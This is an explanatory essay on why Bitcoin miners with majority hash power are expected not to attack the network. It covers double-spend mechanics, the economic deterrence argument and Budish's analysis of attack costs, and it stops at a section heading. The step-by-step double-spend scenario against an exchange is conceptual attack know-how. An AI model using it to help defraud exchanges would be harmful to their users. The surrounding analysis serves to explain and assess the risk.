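# Why Bitcoin miners are expected not to attack their own network, and when that expectation fails

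## What can a miner with most of the computing power do?

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank or other central operator. Many computers keep copies of one public list of payments, the blockchain, and miners compete to add the next batch of payments to it. The design first appeared in 2008 in *Bitcoin: A Peer-to-Peer Electronic Cash System*, published under the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto. Nakamoto acknowledged in the abstract that the record is safe only as long as attackers do not control a majority of the computing power.

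A miner who controls a majority of the computing power, or a group of miners who do so together, can rewrite recent payments and keep new ones out. People often call this a 51% attack, but "majority attack" is more exact because any share above one half is enough. Nothing in Bitcoin's software prevents it. The usual argument for why miners won't do it is that an attack would lower the price of bitcoin, and with it the value of the attacker's own machines, future income and coins. The strength of that argument depends partly on what a majority can do, and on how many machines and how much money it takes to get one.

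### How payments get into the record

A bitcoin payment is a short message that gives the payer's address, the receiver's address, the amount and a digital signature. Only someone with the payer's private key, a secret number, can produce the signature. Because the signature covers the receiver and the amount, nobody can alter the message afterwards.

Signatures alone are not enough to secure a shared list of payments. The economist Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, imagines people writing signed payments into a shared online spreadsheet. Alice could still send the same coins to two people, or delete a payment she made earlier. A bank prevents this by keeping the list itself. Bitcoin has miners compete for the right to add to the list, and makes that right expensive to win.

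Each miner gathers waiting payments into a block, typically one or two thousand of them, and adds the hash of the previous block, which links the blocks into a chain. A hash is a number computed from data, in this case by a function called SHA-256. It looks random and changes completely if the data change at all. The miner then tries one arbitrary value after another in the block until the block's own hash falls below a target. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, but anyone can check a winning guess almost instantly. A miner's chance of finding the next block therefore equals that miner's share of the hash rate, the number of guesses per second that all miners make.

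The protocol resets the mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks so that blocks keep arriving about every ten minutes, however many machines are running. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), which draws on the publisher's own copy of the blockchain, reports that miners found 2,016 blocks in 13.0 days instead of 14 between 14 and 27 November 2026, so the difficulty rose by 7.61%. The previous 2,016 blocks had taken 15.4 days, and the difficulty had fallen by 9.13%. Since 27 November, a block has taken about 620 billion trillion guesses on average.

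The miner who finds a block earns the block reward, which consists of a subsidy and transaction fees. The subsidy is newly issued bitcoin. It began at 50 bitcoin per block, halves roughly every four years and has been 3.125 since April 2024. The fees, which payers attach to their transactions, are small at present, equalling 0.61% of the subsidy in the second half of November.

Nakamoto expected people to mine with ordinary computers and described the system as "one-CPU-one-vote". Miners now use ASICs, chips that compute one hash function and are useless for almost anything else. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) gives manufacturer's figures for one recent machine, the Antminer S21 XP, which makes 270 trillion guesses per second. Running alone, it would find a block about once in 73 years. Few owners can wait that long, so most join a mining pool,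 a service that combines many miners' machines and shares out the rewards. The pool's operator usually chooses the contents of the block, so an operator can control machines that other people own.

Sometimes two miners find a block at nearly the same moment, and for a while there are two versions of the newest history. Bitcoin's software follows the valid chain that contains the most work, which Nakamoto called "the longest chain". Miners have a reason to build on that chain, since a block on the losing branch earns its finder nothing. The next block normally breaks the tie. Everyone's software then drops the losing branch, and any payments that were only on it go back to the queue. This replacement of recent blocks by a rival chain with more work is called a reorganisation. Because small accidental reorganisations happen, a careful receiver waits for several confirmations, customarily six,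 counting from the block that holds the payment to the newest one.

### Why half is the threshold

An attacker can use the same rule to reorganise the chain deliberately and erase a payment. They build a rival branch that starts just before the block holding the payment and try to overtake the public chain. Let q be the attacker's share of the hash rate and p = 1 − q be everyone else's. While the attacker is behind, each new block on either branch shrinks the gap by one with probability q or widens it by one with probability p. Nakamoto pointed out that this is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler who is in debt keeps playing to try to break even.

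Let a be the probability that the attacker ever makes up a deficit of one block. With probability q, the attacker finds the next block and catches up. With probability p, the other miners find it, and the attacker, now two blocks behind, has to make up a one-block deficit twice. So a = q + pa², which has two solutions, a = 1 and a = q/p. If q is below one half, the attacker falls further behind on average and may never catch up, so a = q/p. Making up a deficit of z blocks takes z such recoveries in a row, which has probability (q/p)^z. If q is above one half, q/p is greater than one and cannot be a probability, so a = 1 and the attacker is certain to catch up from any deficit.

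| Attacker's share of hash rate | Chance of ever catching up from 1 block behind | From 6 behind | From 12 behind | Blocks that must follow the payment's block to bring the risk below 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% | 0.0002% | practically zero | 5 |
| 30% | 43% | 0.6% | 0.004% | 24 |
| 40% | 67% | 8.8% | 0.8% | 89 |
| 45% | 82% | 30% | 9% | 340 |
| 50% or more | 100% | 100% | 100% | no number is enough |

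The last column comes from Nakamoto's fuller calculation, which also counts the blocks that the attacker finds in secret while the receiver waits. Nakamoto models their number as a Poisson distribution with mean z·q/p and averages the attacker's chance of catching up over that distribution. The customary six confirmations are the payment's own block plus five more. Waiting for them brings the risk below one in a thousand if the attacker has 10% of the hash rate, but leaves it at 17.7% if the attacker has 30%.

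An attacker with less than half of the computing power may therefore never catch up, and a failed attempt loses money because the blocks on an abandoned secret branch earn nothing. An attacker with more than half is certain to catch up eventually, and only the time varies. A miner with 60% gains, on average, one block on the others for every five that anyone finds, while a miner with 51% gains one for every fifty. An attacker with exactly half also catches up eventually, but the average wait is infinite.

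To gain a majority, a miner already in the network needs just over half of the existing hash rate, while a newcomer with new machines needs more than all of it, because those machines also add to the total.

### What a majority can do

The best-known use of a majority is the double spend: paying with coins, receiving the goods or money, then erasing the payment. Against an exchange, where people trade bitcoin for other currencies, it would go like this:

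1. The attacker deposits 1,000 bitcoin at the exchange in an ordinary payment, and some miner puts it into a block.
2. The attacker meanwhile mines a secret branch from the block before. On this branch a different payment sends the same 1,000 bitcoin to another of the attacker's own addresses.
3. The exchange waits for its usual number of confirmations and credits the deposit. The attacker sells the bitcoin for another currency and withdraws the proceeds.
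4. The attacker publishes the secret branch, which by now contains more work. Everyone's software switches to it. The deposit is gone, and no miner can put it back, because on this version of history the coins have already moved elsewhere.

The attacker ends up with the withdrawn money, the original 1,000 bitcoin and the block rewards on the new branch. An exchange that requires more confirmations makes the attack longer, which changes its cost, but cannot make it fail. The attack also returns other people's payments in the erased blocks to the queue. Most will go into a later block, but a payer who acts quickly could redirect the coins and double spend without owning any mining machines.

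Bitcoin miners did something close to this once, with good intentions. In March 2013 a software bug split the chain in two, and miners agreed to abandon the 24-block branch that the newer version of the software had produced. A merchant had already accepted a deposit of about $10,000 on that branch, and the customer then spent the same coins again on the other branch as an experiment.

A majority miner can also block payments. Any miner can leave a transaction out of a block, but this achieves little by itself because the next miner will probably include it and collect the fee. A majority miner, however, can refuse to build on any block that contains the payment. Its own branch will outgrow the other, so the block with the payment will drop out of the record and its miner will lose the reward. Other miners who understand this have a reason to leave the payment out too, so the majority miner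 may seldom need to carry out the threat. It could even block every payment, because empty blocks are valid and users' software would accept an endless run of them.

A miner with most of the hash rate can also collect all the rewards, without targeting any payments, by ignoring every block that other miners find. Miners as a group receive about 450 new bitcoin a day (144 blocks at 3.125 each), so a miner with 60% of the hash rate normally earns about 270. When this miner starts discarding rivals' blocks, its daily income at first stays at 270, because the chain grows at only 60% of its former speed. At the next difficulty reset, at most about 23 days later, the difficulty falls to match the slower chain, blocks arrive every ten minutes again, and the miner earns the full 450 bitcoin a day. The other 40% of the machines earn nothing, and their owners would presumably switch them off.

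A weaker version of this trick works with less than half of the computing power. As Budish recounts, Eyal and Sirer showed in 2014 that a large enough minority can sometimes raise its share of the rewards by holding back a block and extending it in private while other miners waste their effort. The scheme is not a way to double spend.

### What a majority cannot do

A miner with most of the computing power can determine which of several valid transaction histories the network accepts, but cannot make it accept an invalid one. Each user's software checks blocks independently and rejects any that break the rules, however much work went into them.

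A miner with most of the computing power cannot spend other people's coins, because that requires a signature made with their private keys. It cannot issue extra coins either. If a miner claimed a subsidy of 4 bitcoin instead of 3.125, users' software would reject the block, and the miner would have wasted the electricity. To change such a rule, the attacker would have to persuade users to install different software. Some lightweight wallets, however, do not check payments in full and only look at which chain has the most work. Nakamoto acknowledged that an attacker with a majority can fool these wallets with invented transactions for as long as the majority lasts, and advised businesses that receive frequent payments to run the full software themselves.

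Old payments are also fairly safe, because the older they are, the longer they take to erase. A miner with 60% of the computing power who started today to erase everything since yesterday would need about five days to overtake the public chain. Erasing the past year would take about five years.

A majority cannot attack unnoticed. When the attacker publishes the secret branch, every full copy of the software registers that one run of blocks has replaced another. Persistent censorship is visible too, because valid blocks keep dropping out of the chain. Nakamoto's attacker hopes only that detection comes too late for the victim. The economic argument depends on this visibility, since the price can only react to an attack that people can see.

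### How large the network is

Nobody counts miners' guesses directly, so analysts infer the hash rate from the difficulty and the speed at which blocks arrive. Luck affects that speed, so published figures can differ a good deal. A one-day estimate rests on about 144 blocks and has a random error of about 8%, while an estimate over 2,016 blocks has an error closer to 2%. Long averages are therefore more reliable. BTC Mining Markets gives an average of 1,038 exahashes per second (EH/s) from 14 to 27 November 2026, where an exahash is a million trillion guesses. This is compatible with a separate series from the mining company Luxor, in which the 30-day average was 938 EH/s in July (Hashrate Index, 2026). Matching the November figure would take about 3.8 million S21 XP machines. Belov reports an expected difficulty cut of 6.59%, which implies roughly 970 EH/s in early December, so some miners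 have probably switched off since the November measurement.

The price has moved much more. It was about $60,000 in late November. On 5 December it dropped below $41,000, around half its level of a month earlier, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). It was back at $44,600 shortly afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site CoinDesk. At that price the 20.1 million coins issued so far are worth roughly $900 billion. Traders had been alarmed by news that AI models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. This section assumes that nobody has a mathematical shortcut for SHA-256 mining. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), the two AI companies concerned, confirmed the weaknesses without naming an algorithm, and 凤凰网 notes that there is no public evidence of a break in Bitcoin's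 cryptography.

Miners' income has fallen with the price. Belov reports that on 6 December miners earned a record low of $19.04 a day for each petahash per second (a thousandth of an exahash). Multiplied by the hash rate, that is about $20 million a day for all miners, which matches the value of the 450 new bitcoin issued each day at $44,600 each. In July, with the price near $63,700, VanEck's *Mid-July 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) put the figure at $28.5 million. The protocol fixes the number of new coins, so miners' total dollar income moves almost one for one with the price.

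Electricity use has to be estimated from the machines miners run. The S21 XP draws 3,645 watts and uses 13.5 joules per trillion guesses, while the older S19K Pro uses 23. If every miner ran the newer model, the network would draw about 14 gigawatts; with the older one, it would draw about 24. Actual use is probably nearer 14 gigawatts at the moment. Belov calculates that at five cents per kilowatt-hour, the S19K Pro loses about a dollar a day, while the S21 XP still makes a profit of 77 cents before any other expense.

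## Why would such a miner choose not to attack?

In section 6 of the 2008 Bitcoin paper, Nakamoto considers a "greedy attacker" with more computing power than all the honest miners together. The attacker could use that power to steal back his own payments or to mine new coins. Nakamoto argues that mining is the better choice because the rules already award such a miner more new coins than everyone else combined, and because breaking them would undermine "the validity of his own wealth". Nakamoto claims only that the incentive "may help encourage nodes to stay honest".

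In November 2008, a reader of the cryptography mailing list objected that criminals already controlled networks of 100,000 or more hijacked computers. Nakamoto replied in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* that someone who used such machines to overpower the Bitcoin network would not be "instantly rich". The only fraud open to them would be double spending, which Nakamoto compared to bouncing a cheque. Nakamoto doubted that it would make as much money as mining.

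Comparing the income from mining with the income from double spending doesn't settle much, because a double spender also mines and keeps the block rewards if their branch wins. The argument therefore depends mostly on Nakamoto's second reason, the attacker's own wealth. In 2008 that wealth was mainly coins, since an ordinary computer has other uses if bitcoin becomes worthless. It now also includes mining hardware, because the ASICs that have dominated mining since 2013 have no other use, as Budish notes.

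The Bitcoin Wiki, a reference site that Bitcoin users edit, extended the argument to mining equipment. In the 2020 wording, which Budish quotes, a miner with more than half of the hash rate is better off scaling back and leaving the network alone, because an attack would reduce both the value of their equipment and their income. On the current *Weaknesses* page, the editors list the majority attack under "Probably not a problem" and write that a profit-seeking miner should always gain more by following the rules. They consider the most likely attacker to be a government, which is not a profit-seeking miner.

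Nobody has successfully carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin, according to the Bitcoin Wiki's *Majority attack* page, although attackers have succeeded against some smaller coins. This is consistent with the argument that a miner with a majority of the mining power would choose not to attack, but it could also be because a majority is too hard to get.

### What the miner can lose

According to the argument, a miner that attacks risks its machines, its future mining income and the coins it holds. Counting the first two separately would count the same loss twice, because an ASIC can only mine, so its price is what people will pay for its future income. Suppose a machine will earn $2,000 over its life after electricity, in today's money. Nobody would pay much more than $2,000 for it, and its owner would not sell it for much less. If an attack makes bitcoin worthless, the owner loses $2,000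 in total, whether that is counted as the machine's value or as its future income.

*A model for Bitcoin's security* explains the same idea in terms of coins. Because mining needs a large upfront investment, miners in effect buy in advance half of the coins they expect to mine over the next two years. Anything that lowers the value of those coins before they arrive hurts the miners who have paid for them.

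Some miners also have assets that a buyer of their machines would not get, such as a long-term contract for cheap electricity. If such an asset is valuable only because of mining, its value belongs in the same sum, but again only once.

Miners can also lose on the coins they hold, most of which they hold by choice. Bitcoin's rules force them to hold only the newest ones, because nobody can spend a block reward until about 100 blocks later, or roughly 17 hours. *The Blockchain Folk Theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2019) calls the resulting stake a "vested interest". This stake is small, since the last 100 blocks together carry 312.5 new bitcoin, worth about $14 million at $44,600 each. A miner who sells new coins as soon as the rules allow has little to protect except machines.

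### The deterrence inequality

All of this fits into one sum, which compares what an attack brings in with what it costs.

The first case is a miner who double spends and has no interests outside mining. This miner gains V, the proceeds moved out of bitcoin before the attack becomes public. Proceeds still in bitcoin at that point lose value along with all other coins, so they count as coins held.

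The first cost is the flow cost, X, which is the cost of running or renting the machines during the attack minus the block rewards the attacker's branch earns. X may be small, and Budish describes ideal conditions in which it is zero.

The other costs depend on Δ, the lasting fall in price caused by the attack, as a fraction. If Δ is 0.3, bitcoin ends up 30% below where it would have been without the attack, so a fall that would have happened anyway, like the recent one, doesn't count. An attacker holding coins worth Q loses ΔQ. The attacker's machines, worth K, lose a larger fraction of their value, because the electricity bill stays the same when the price falls. Budish shows that this fraction is Δ/μ, where μ is the share of mining cost that is capital, the rest being mainly electricity. The machines can't lose more than their whole value, so the term is min(1, Δ/μ)K, where min is the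 smaller of the two numbers.

Three more terms cover people with interests elsewhere:

- S is the notional size of a short position, a trade that gains when the price falls. It gains ΔS on paper. The attacker collects only a share φ of that, since an exchange may halt trading, run out of money or refuse to pay.
- B is any benefit outside the market, such as a political aim or a payment from someone who wants Bitcoin damaged.
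- L is punishment, for example a fine or a prison sentence, in money terms and weighted by how likely it is.

An attack then pays if

**V + φΔS + B > X + min(1, Δ/μ)K + ΔQ + L**

Here is an example with invented numbers. A miner with a majority of the hash rate owns machines worth K = $5 billion and coins worth Q = $1 billion. Capital makes up 40% of mining cost, so μ = 0.4, and everyone expects an attack to permanently lower the price by 30%, so Δ = 0.3. The miner has no short position, no outside benefit and no fear of punishment, and X is zero.

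The machines lose 0.3/0.4 = 75% of their value, or $3.75 billion, and the coins lose $0.3 billion. The total is $4.05 billion, so any double spend worth less than that loses the miner money. Subtracting lost future income as well would count the machines' loss twice, raising the total to $7.8 billion and making the network seem nearly twice as safe as it is.

The result depends heavily on the price fall:

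| Lasting fall in price | Loss on machines | Loss on coins | Smallest double spend that pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | anything above zero |
| 10% | $1.25bn | $0.1bn | $1.35bn |
| 20% | $2.5bn | $0.2bn | $2.7bn |
| 30% | $3.75bn | $0.3bn | $4.05bn |
| 40% | $5bn | $0.4bn | $5.4bn |
| 60% | $5bn | $0.6bn | $5.6bn |

Once the price has fallen 40%, the machines are worthless and only the coins can lose more value. Suppose there is an even chance of no fall and of a 60% fall. The average fall is still 30%, but the average loss is only $2.8 billion, less than a certain 30% fall would cause, because the machines lose no more value in a 60% fall than in a 40% one. An attacker who cares only about averages is therefore easier to tempt when the market's reaction is hard to predict.

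The example favours the attacker by ignoring that they need $4.05 billion of bitcoin to double spend that amount, and this miner has only $1 billion. If they can borrow the rest, they return the same number of coins afterwards, so the threshold stays at $4.05 billion. If they have to buy the coins, the ones they get back after the reorganisation are worth less, so the threshold rises to about $5.4 billion, or 120,000 bitcoin at $44,600 each. It is hard to see any exchange accepting deposits on that scale and paying out within hours.

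This calculation works best for a one-off attack, after which the miner goes back to ordinary mining. It works less well if the miner uses the majority to discard every rival block and collect all the rewards. A miner with 60% of the hash rate would then earn 450 bitcoin a day instead of 270. Even after a 30% fall in price, 450 bitcoin would be worth as much as 315 were before, so the miner's income would have gone up. The attack would leave the miner worse off only if the price fell by a larger percentage than the other miners' share of the hash rate, which is 40% in this case and 49% for a miner with 51%.

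In the inequality, the extra rewards make X negative, and more so the longer the attack lasts. *A model for Bitcoin's security* concentrates on what miners have paid for in advance, but here the miner collects more coins than it paid for. The essay *block publication incentives for miners*, on the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd's website, describes this strategy as natural for a majority miner who thinks only of the short term. Once its competitors have gone out of business, the miner can save money by switching off some machines. The drawback is again that Bitcoin's price could fall, since a Bitcoin that only one miner can mine is a "rather dubious investment".

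### What the argument takes for granted

The terms on the right-hand side deter a miner only if five assumptions hold. In each of the main ways the deterrent can fail, one of these assumptions is false.

1. The price falls and stays down. If it doesn't, the losses on machines and coins vanish and only the flow cost and any punishment remain. A brief dip costs little, because machines earn their money over years and their owner can wait. Nobody has seen the market react to a majority attack on Bitcoin, so the evidence has to come from smaller coins.

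2. The person who decides to attack bears the loss. A pool operator can direct machines that belong to thousands of other people, and someone who rents machines hands them back afterwards. In either case K is close to zero in the attacker's own sum, however much the machines are worth. Small miners have a related problem. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) contains a model in which most of the cost of a small miner's decision to join an attack falls on others. To take another invented case, suppose a miner's machines are worth $10 million and would lose $7.5 million in a successful attack. That loss arrives whether or not this miner takes part. If joining raises the chance of success by one percentage point, it costs the miner $75,000 on average, and a slightly larger bribe is enough.

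3. The attacker is not hedged. In the main example, a short position of $13.5 billion that paid out in full would cancel the whole $4.05 billion loss, and a larger one would turn the price fall into a profit.

4. The attacker wants money, and wants it from Bitcoin. In *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining* (2013), Kroll, Davey and Felten compare one who does not to Auric Goldfinger, the film villain who planned to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own gold would rise in value. Goldfinger was as greedy as Nakamoto's attacker, but his wealth was elsewhere. Other attackers might want no money at all. For all of them B is large, and nothing in the mining market limits it.

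5. Nobody outside offers a reward or makes a threat. The Bitcoin Wiki's editors suggest that a government could gain a majority by imposing rules on private miners within its borders. If it threatened to confiscate the machines of anyone who refused, the miner in the example would lose $5 billion by refusing and $4.05 billion by obeying. The same investment that normally discourages an attack would then be a reason to take part in one.

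The second assumption is partly about organisation. In *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability*, the computer scientist Szabo calls miners "partially trusted fiduciaries". He thinks it matters who the largest ones are, because an attack depends in practice on whether somebody can "convince and coordinate the 51%". He adds that the people who did so might call it "enlightened governance" rather than an attack.

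### What game theory has shown

Economists and computer scientists have also studied whether miners who care only about income will build on the longest chain. Biais and colleagues test what they call the blockchain folk theorem, the common but unproven belief that the system automatically produces one agreed record. They analyse mining as a game and look for equilibria, situations in which no miner can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

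In this model, each miner finds blocks at random, at a rate that depends on the miner's computing power and not on which branch the miner chooses. A block pays its finder in the coins of its branch, which are worth more when more miners work on that branch. Miners can't find more blocks by switching branches, so they earn the most when every block they find pays the maximum. This happens when everyone follows the longest chain, so no miner can gain by deviating. Honest mining is therefore an equilibrium, and it gives all miners the highest possible income.

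The same reasoning supports other equilibria. If all miners expect the others to go back a few blocks at some signal and start a new branch, each will do the same, because a block that nobody else builds on is worthless. The abandoned blocks then pay nothing. A lasting split is also possible, in which some miners move to a new branch while those who have earned the most on the old one stay to protect what they hold. This requires at least half of the miners to move.

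The split of March 2013 is an example. Biais and colleagues' 2018 slides reproduce part of the discussion among developers and miners. The branch from the newer software was longer, and one developer pointed out that the first rule of Bitcoin was to follow the majority. The operator of a large pool, BTC Guild, then offered to move to the older version, 0.7: "I can single handedly put 0.7 back to the majority hash power." The pool moved, and the longer branch was abandoned. The price dropped 25% while miners did not know which branch would win, which supports the model's assumption that a coin's value depends on miners agreeing. The episode also shows that a single pool could decide which branch won.

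These results do not show what a miner with a majority would do. Budish points out that the papers in this literature assume all miners are "small", which rules out a majority attack. That description does not exactly fit the model of Biais and colleagues, whose miners can be large enough to consider how their own choices affect the value of a branch. But that value depends on the number of miners on the branch, not on their hash rate, and a branch with only one miner pays nothing. A miner with 60% of the hash rate who started a rival branch alone would therefore earn nothing in the model, whereas in Bitcoin everyone's software would switch to that branch. Biais and colleagues also exclude double spending from the question they study.

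Later work has mostly studied the same case. *Mean Field Analysis of Blockchain Systems* (2026) treats miners as a large crowd in which each one responds to the average behaviour of the rest and none is large enough to attack the network. Following the longest chain is again an equilibrium, and under the model's conditions it is the only rule that minimizes wasted blocks.

Other results are less reassuring, even when participants are small. *Achieving Consensus on Blockchains* (Ebrahimi, Guennewig and colleagues, 2025) defines consensus as agreement on the correct record with no incentive to omit or alter past data. It finds that the longest-chain rule fails to produce consensus when users differ enough from one another, though other strategies do produce it. As Budish reports, Carlsten and colleagues showed in 2016 that following the longest chain is an equilibrium only if newly issued coins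 make up a large enough share of miners' pay. New coins now make up more than 99% of that pay, but the number issued per block keeps halving.

Budish's game allows one player to take a majority. Honest mining is then an equilibrium only if miners' total rewards over the time an attack takes are at least roughly as large as the gain from attacking. That version of the game leaves out any loss on the attacker's machines or coins.

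## How much does an attack cost if the machines keep their value?

In the last section's example, a miner who attacked lost about $4 billion, nearly all of it on machines. An attacker who rents the machines, or can resell them at the old price, avoids that loss. If the attacker also holds few coins and fears no punishment, the only cost left in the deterrence inequality is the flow cost, X, which is net of block rewards.

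In *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018), Budish set out what this means for Bitcoin in three short equations. He expanded the argument in *Trust at Scale*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

### The three equations

The first equation describes ordinary mining. Let N be the amount of computing power that honest miners run, c the cost of running one unit of it for the ten minutes an average block takes, and P the block reward in dollars. The cost c covers electricity and the rental price of the machine. Each unit finds the next block with probability 1/N, so it earns P/N per block on average. If that is more than c, people add machines until the profit is gone. If it is less, they switch some off. The total therefore settles where

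**N·c = P**

Miners as a group spend about as much on each block as the block pays.

The second equation describes an outside attacker, one who must bring new machines to match the whole network. This attacker runs A times as much computing power as all the honest miners together, where A is greater than 1. The attack lasts t(A) blocks, measured by how long honest miners normally take to find that many. Running the machines costs A·N·c per block, so the attack loses money if

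**A·t(A)·N·c > V**

where V is again the proceeds of the double spend. Since N·c equals P, the two conditions combine into a third:

**P > V / (A·t(A))**

The network is safe only if P, the reward for a single block, exceeds some fraction of V, the most that anyone could steal in one attack. An attacker collects V once, but Bitcoin's users pay P, through new coins and fees, every ten minutes for as long as the system runs.

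The cost of protection also rises in proportion to the amount at stake, so ten times as much to steal requires ten times the reward to miners. By contrast, a lock usually adds more to a house's security than it costs, and breaking modern encryption takes vastly more computation than using it. Budish credits Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, with an early informal version of this point. In 2016, Buterin complained that with mining, "cost of attack and cost of defense are at a 1:1 ratio".

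### How long a double spend takes

To calculate t(A), Budish assumes that the attacker makes payments over k consecutive blocks and that the victims wait for e more blocks before handing over goods or money. Meanwhile, the attacker mines a secret branch. The attack can end once every victim has handed over the goods or money, which takes n = k + e blocks on the public chain, and the secret branch is longer than the public one.

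Growing by n blocks takes the public chain n blocks' worth of time on average. If the secret branch is already ahead by then, the attacker publishes it at once. If it is i blocks behind, the attacker has to gain i + 1 blocks. The attacker gains A − 1 blocks, on average, for each block the honest miners find, so this takes another (i + 1)/(A − 1). Averaging over the possible deficits gives

**t(A) = n + Σ Pr(i)·(i + 1)/(A − 1)**

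where the sum runs from i = 0 to n. Pr(i) is the probability that the attacker has found exactly n − i blocks when the honest miners find their nth, given that each new block is the attacker's with probability A/(1 + A).

In Budish's base case, k and e are both six, so spending and waiting together take two hours. An attacker with a bare majority, 51.2% of the enlarged network (A = 1.05), needs 56.6 blocks on average, or more than nine hours, and spends the equivalent of 59.4 block rewards. An attacker with five times the honest computing power finishes in 12 blocks, but runs so many machines that the attack costs 60 rewards. The cheapest choice is 1.43 times the honest computing power, or 59% of the enlarged network. The attack then lasts 13.99 blocks, about two hours and twenty minutes, and costs 1.43 × 13.99 = 20 block rewards. To deter it, P must be at least one twentieth of V, or 5%.

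The table gives Budish's results for other waiting times. The last column is the cost of the attack multiplied by the present block reward of about $140,000 (3.125 bitcoin at $44,600 each, plus fees).

| Blocks of spending and waiting | Cheapest attacker, as a multiple of honest hash rate | Cost of attack, in block rewards | Reward needed per block, as a share of V | Yearly cost of deterring a $1bn theft | Largest theft the present reward deters |
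| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (10 minutes) | 2.21 | 3.7 | 26.74% | $14.1 trillion | $0.5m |
| 6 (1 hour) | 1.57 | 11.7 | 8.55% | $4.5 trillion | $1.6m |
| 12 (2 hours) | 1.43 | 20.0 | 5.00% | $2.6 trillion | $2.8m |
| 36 (6 hours) | 1.28 | 50.2 | 1.99% | $1.0 trillion | $7.0m |
| 144 (1 day) | 1.16 | 174.4 | 0.57% | $301bn | $24m |
| 1,008 (1 week) | 1.07 | 1,099 | 0.09% | $47.8bn | $154m |

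In the base case, deterring a $1 billion theft takes a reward of $50 million per block, or about $2.6 trillion a year across 52,560 blocks. Miners currently earn about $7.4 billion a year. Deterring a $40 billion theft would take roughly the whole world's economic output in 2023. Spread over the 2,000 or so payments in a block, the $50 million comes to $25,000 per payment, and small payments need the same protection as large ones. If no attack could bring in more than $1,000, a scenario that fits Bitcoin's early years, the cost would be 2.5 cents per payment.

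A higher bitcoin price does little to deter attacks. The economist Joshua Gans observed in Digitopoly's *A limit to Bitcoin scale?* that the gain from double spending rises with the value of bitcoin, as the block reward does. In the base case, the cost of an attack deters the theft of about 63 bitcoin whether the price is $40,000 or $400,000. The next halving of the subsidy will cut that to about 31 bitcoin unless fees rise.

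### Why the attack may cost nothing

The second equation includes only the attacker's spending, not the block rewards on the winning branch. In the base case, the attacker spends the equivalent of 20 block rewards to find about 20 blocks, so the rewards repay the whole cost.

Budish proves a theorem that gives the exact conditions for this. Let κ be the attacker's extra running cost compared with honest miners (0.1 if it is 10% higher), and Δ the lasting fall in price. Let D be the difficulty before the attack and D′ the difficulty on the attacker's branch. The attacker spends (1 + κ)·A·t·N·c and finds A·t·D/D′ blocks, each worth (1 − Δ)·P after the price fall. Because N·c = P, the difference between cost and income is

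**X = A·t·P·[(1 + κ) − (1 − Δ)·D/D′]**

With no extra running cost, no change in difficulty and no price fall, the bracket is 1 − 1 and X is zero, whatever the values of A, t and P. (Budish also subtracts the fall in value of the coins the attacker keeps, which the deterrence inequality counts under ΔQ.) A larger block reward then doesn't raise the net cost of an attack. It attracts more honest machines, so the attacker has to spend more, but the attacker's income rises by the same amount.

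The result also holds for an inside attacker, one who turns existing machines against the network. While a miner with 59% of the hash rate works on a secret branch, the public chain grows at only 41% of its usual speed, so the base-case attack takes as long as 34 blocks normally would, or nearly six hours. The miner finds 20 blocks during the attack, the same number it would have found by mining honestly for that time (59% of 34).

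Budish's 2018 version put the net cost higher, at (A − 1)·t block rewards, or about six in the base case, because it counted only one reward for the attacker per normal block interval. Several economists then pointed out that the attacker earns a reward for every block on the winning branch, and the final version includes the correction.

Budish calls a frictionless attack unrealistic and uses it as a benchmark, but moderate frictions do not change the result much. Suppose the attacker's machines cost 10% more to run and Bitcoin's price falls by 30%. The bracket is then 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4, and X comes to about $1.1 million at the present reward. Difficulty rarely matters, because an attack this short fits easily between two resets.

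Leshno, Pass and Shi (2024), in *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails*, prove a more general result. They define the economic security of a payment record as the least an attacker must spend to make honest users' copies disagree about a payment that one of them had treated as final. If anyone can rent computing power at a constant price and miners care only about profit, Bitcoin's economic security is zero, however large the block reward is. Requiring more confirmations doesn't raise it, and neither does perfect monitoring of the network by the merchant, because the attacker can start the rival branch after the merchant has handed over the goods. Catching up then takes longer, but the rewards cover the cost of the extra time.

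### When the cost is slightly negative

Gans and Halaburda (2023), in *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*, add transaction fees to the model. An inside attacker takes machines away from the public chain, so the attacker's branch can win with less than the old total hash rate. Blocks on that branch arrive more slowly than normal, so more payments pile up between them. If more payments are waiting than fit into a block, the attacker can pick the ones with the highest fees and earns more per block than before. The attack then makes a small profit even without double spending.

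The attacker does not need to own a majority beforehand. A miner with somewhat less than half can add outside machines if they are not too expensive. Gans and Halaburda also show that any miner could rent machines from other miners for slightly more than those miners would have earned, and still be better off.

The profit is tiny at present. Fees are worth about $850 per block. An attacker with 59% of the hash rate would wait about 70% longer for each block, which could raise the fees in it by at most 70%, or roughly $600. Over 20 blocks that is at most $12,000, against machine costs of $2.8 million. A 0.5% fall in bitcoin's price would cancel the profit. The effect would matter more if fees replaced the subsidy as miners' main income, which Bitcoin's design eventually requires.

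It also depends on other miners staying away. Higher fees on the public chain attract new machines, and if enough equally efficient ones arrive, the attacker has to match the old total after all. An outside attacker takes a small net loss instead of a gain, because more blocks than usual share the same payments and each carries lower fees. The attacker can keep that loss below the fees of a single block by switching off the machines as soon as the secret branch is one block ahead.

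A majority miner who ignores rivals' blocks for weeks earns far more than this, because the difficulty eventually falls. Gans and Halaburda argue that a short attack can pay for itself before then.

### What a cheat loses in an ordinary relationship

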